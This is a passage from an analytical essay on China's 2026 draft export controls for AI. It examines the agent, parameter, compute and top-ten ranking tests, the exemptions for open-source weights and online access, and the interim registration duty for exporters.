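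A separate agent entry requires several conditions together and seems aimed at military command. The system must plan at least 20 steps deep or run at least 10 agents, control at least 10 units with a delay of no more than 200 milliseconds, and beat more than 90 percent of humans on a standard test of strategic play. The programs that Chinese companies built to play *StarCraft II* and *Honor of Kings* may well meet every condition, because a program that plays such games well has to plan ahead, move many units and react quickly. Since these abilities tend to occur together, the entry probably covers more systems than it would if the conditions were independent. 荣 notes that the games themselves could be sold abroad freely, while the decision engine behind them might need a licence.

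The geospatial entry of January 2020 also required programs to meet several conditions at once, but one condition was so unusual that hardly any program met it. The Chinese entry covers too many programs, because its conditions all describe a single skill in different ways.

### Size and rank

Two of the three tests for large models measure size, but they overlap less than one might expect. A model with 2 trillion parameters that uses a twentieth of them for each token meets the parameter test, but training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations, only about an eighth of the compute threshold. A model with 500 billion parameters that uses all of them for each token takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train on 40 trillion tokens, so it meets the compute test with a quarter as many parameters as the first.

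Today the parameter test has the more visible effect. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) names Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as models with more than 2 trillion parameters, although the draft names no models. 荣 adds Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. Outsiders can't easily tell how many Chinese models meet the compute test, because developers rarely publish their compute figures.

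The ranking test adds different information because it measures how well a model performs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which is below the size threshold, but one ranking places it among the ten most capable models in the world. A test of size alone could miss it, and would also miss later models that match its performance with fewer parameters.

A fixed threshold goes out of date as training becomes more efficient and large runs become common. In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), an interview transcript, the ministry's spokesperson promises that it will remove technology from the catalogue once it is no longer advanced. That would free harmless models above the threshold from control, but it would not cover small models that have become powerful while staying below it.

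A rule that covers the ten highest-ranked models needs no revision, because older models drop out as better ones arrive. If a model enters in third place and developers elsewhere release two better ones each month, it will be in eleventh place after four months. Under this test, its owner may then export it freely, although it can still do everything it could do before.

This is sensible for a government that wants to protect a lead. If ten better models exist, a rival probably gains little from the eleventh. It makes much less sense for the ministry's other stated aim, keeping dangerous abilities from "non-state actors and malicious entities", because a model that can help with a serious cyberattack is still dangerous when ten others are better. The draft's separate entry on malicious code would have to address that risk.

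Even if the aim is to protect a lead, a top-ten test fits China's position awkwardly. The leading models are American, so American companies would learn little from the abilities of a Chinese model ranked ninth. They might learn more from how its developers built it with fewer and slower chips. The entry covers a large model's "core technology", which could include such methods, but coverage depends on the model's rank, not on how much computing the methods save.

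Exporters also need to know which ranking counts. Leaderboards use different tests and rank models differently, and some list several versions of one model separately. If versions of American models filled the top ten, the criterion would cover no Chinese models, though it might cover several if each developer were limited to one place. 荣's account of the annex doesn't specify a leaderboard or the date on which the rank is fixed. A company that signs a contract when its model is ranked twelfth would want to know whether a better score a week later makes the deal subject to controls.

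An unreleased model has no public rank, and it may be the one most worth protecting. If it is large, the compute and parameter tests can cover it, because its developer has records of both figures. Joining these tests to the rank test with an "or" is therefore justified, since the rank test covers efficient models already on the market that the other two could miss.

### What publication and online access leave outside

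These tests would cover most of China's best models, but the exclusions remove most of them. The draft does not apply to technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. DeepSeek has published the full weights of V4-Pro under a permissive licence, so the ranking test has no practical effect on it. The same is true of the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8-Max. Of the four models that 荣 discusses, only ERNIE 5.0 is closed and remains fully covered.

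A company that wants to open-source a restricted model in future would need a licence, but would get it automatically. 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, say this would let companies export practically as soon as they file. The same rule would apply to Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad and to joint research that uses foreign resources.

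Leaving published weights uncontrolled makes sense because no licence can recall them. An automatic licence for weights that are still secret is harder to explain as a security measure. A firm would face a review if it sold its best model to one foreign customer, but almost none if it gave the same model to everyone. The licence does give the government advance notice of a release, and a later government could make approval less automatic. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, cites the agency's July report that Chinese officials had talked to companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

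The draft also excludes online access, so a foreign customer may use a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Companies may also install light versions on users' devices. The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model in a foreign customer's data centre would therefore need a licence, while running it on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad would qualify for an automatic licence.

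The Chinese draft treats the weights as the export and access as a service, which answers in advance the question that the American order against Anthropic left open. Exporters know what the rule covers, and millions of harmless users keep their accounts. But foreign armies, and laboratories that want to distil the model, can also keep theirs.

That leaves a fairly small set of transactions, namely selling, licensing or installing abroad a powerful model that its owner has kept closed, or selling the company that owns it. The draft could matter a great deal for these. 荣 traces the revision partly to the agent company Manus. The authorities blocked its sale to Meta in April, and in August it announced that it would stay independent. Under the new entries, officials could have objected to such a sale because of the technology itself.

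### Registration before the rule is final

One part of the announcement took effect at once, on 16 October. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, exporters of any listed technology must register the export with the Ministry of Commerce beforehand, and must also register exports that they have begun but not finished. The requirement covers transferring ownership of the technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, and a change that puts its owner under foreign control. The ministry may also require registration in other cases by notice, much as American officials do with an "is informed" letter. Exporters must state on the form who will receive the technology, in which country, for what use and at what price.

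Companies have to apply tests that may still change. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) quotes Ting Peng, a trade lawyer, who expects the duty to cover cross-border investments and corporate deals as well as ordinary technology transfers. Leonhard Xu, a consultant at Sinolytics in Berlin, points out that in most cases export control doesn't mean an export ban. For now a company has to fill in a form, but a buyer may hesitate to pay for technology that could need a licence or become unsellable before the deal closes.

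Registration could also give officials a count of the exports the rule covers before they make it final, which almost none of the rules described so far provided. One of the ministry's stated reasons for registration is to learn about the demand for such exports. If the register lists hundreds of office agents and hardly any military ones, officials who check it will know that the planning condition is too broad. They will learn less about what the tests miss, because nobody registers an export that the draft doesn't list.

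Neither country's rule would do much to restrict the method in the paper on faster training. An American could invest in a Chinese start-up that had invented the method, as long as the start-up had not trained a large model and intended no forbidden or reportable use. Under the Chinese draft, the method would be unrestricted once it was published. If a company kept it secret and used it in a top-ten model, the method might count as that model's core technology and need a licence. A university group that had tried the same method only on small networks could license it abroad without government approval.
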